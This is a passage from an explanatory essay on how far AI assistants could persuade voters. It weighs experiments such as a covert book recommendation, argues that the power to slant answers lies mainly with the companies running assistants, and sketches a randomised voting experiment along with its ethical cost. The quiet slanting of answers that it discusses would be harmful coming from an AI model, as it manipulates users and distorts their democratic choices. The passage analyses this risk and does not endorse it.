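This is close to a worst case. It assumes that every assistant argues for the same side, but ordinary assistants usually aren't instructed to argue for one. Someone who asks when the polls open or what a party's tax policy is may also read one answer and leave, which gives the assistant far less time to persuade them than it had in the experiments. Journalists or rival parties could ask the same questions and expose an obvious slant, though a subtle one would be harder to prove.

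A subtle slant might still affect choices. Huxiu describes an experiment from the *Science* feature in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it. If half would have chosen that book anyway, the recommendation added 18 percentage points. Choosing a book matters much less than choosing a government, but this experiment is closer to how people use assistants than a nine-minute political argument is.

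The power to slant answers this way belongs mainly to the companies that run the assistants. A campaign can try to influence the answers from outside, as marketers already do by writing web pages they hope assistants will draw on, but it can't instruct the model. The objection that AI can't make people listen therefore applies to most campaigns, but much less to the few companies that run the assistants.

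There seems to be no public randomised test of a persuasive chatbot by a 2026 midterm campaign. Campaigns often keep their tests private, and academic studies of an election usually take months to appear, so some may still emerge. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* argues that experiments on short-term attitudes can't by themselves explain how language models persuade, and draws on communication theory for other approaches.

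A company with a popular assistant could run a much more informative experiment than a campaign could. It would randomly assign consenting users who had already asked about an election to a persuasive or a neutral assistant, then ask them how they had voted. With the rates from the worked example, the difference between the groups would be 2.5 percentage points, and about 6,300 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The ethical difficulty is that a successful experiment would change real votes, which could decide the winner of a close local race.
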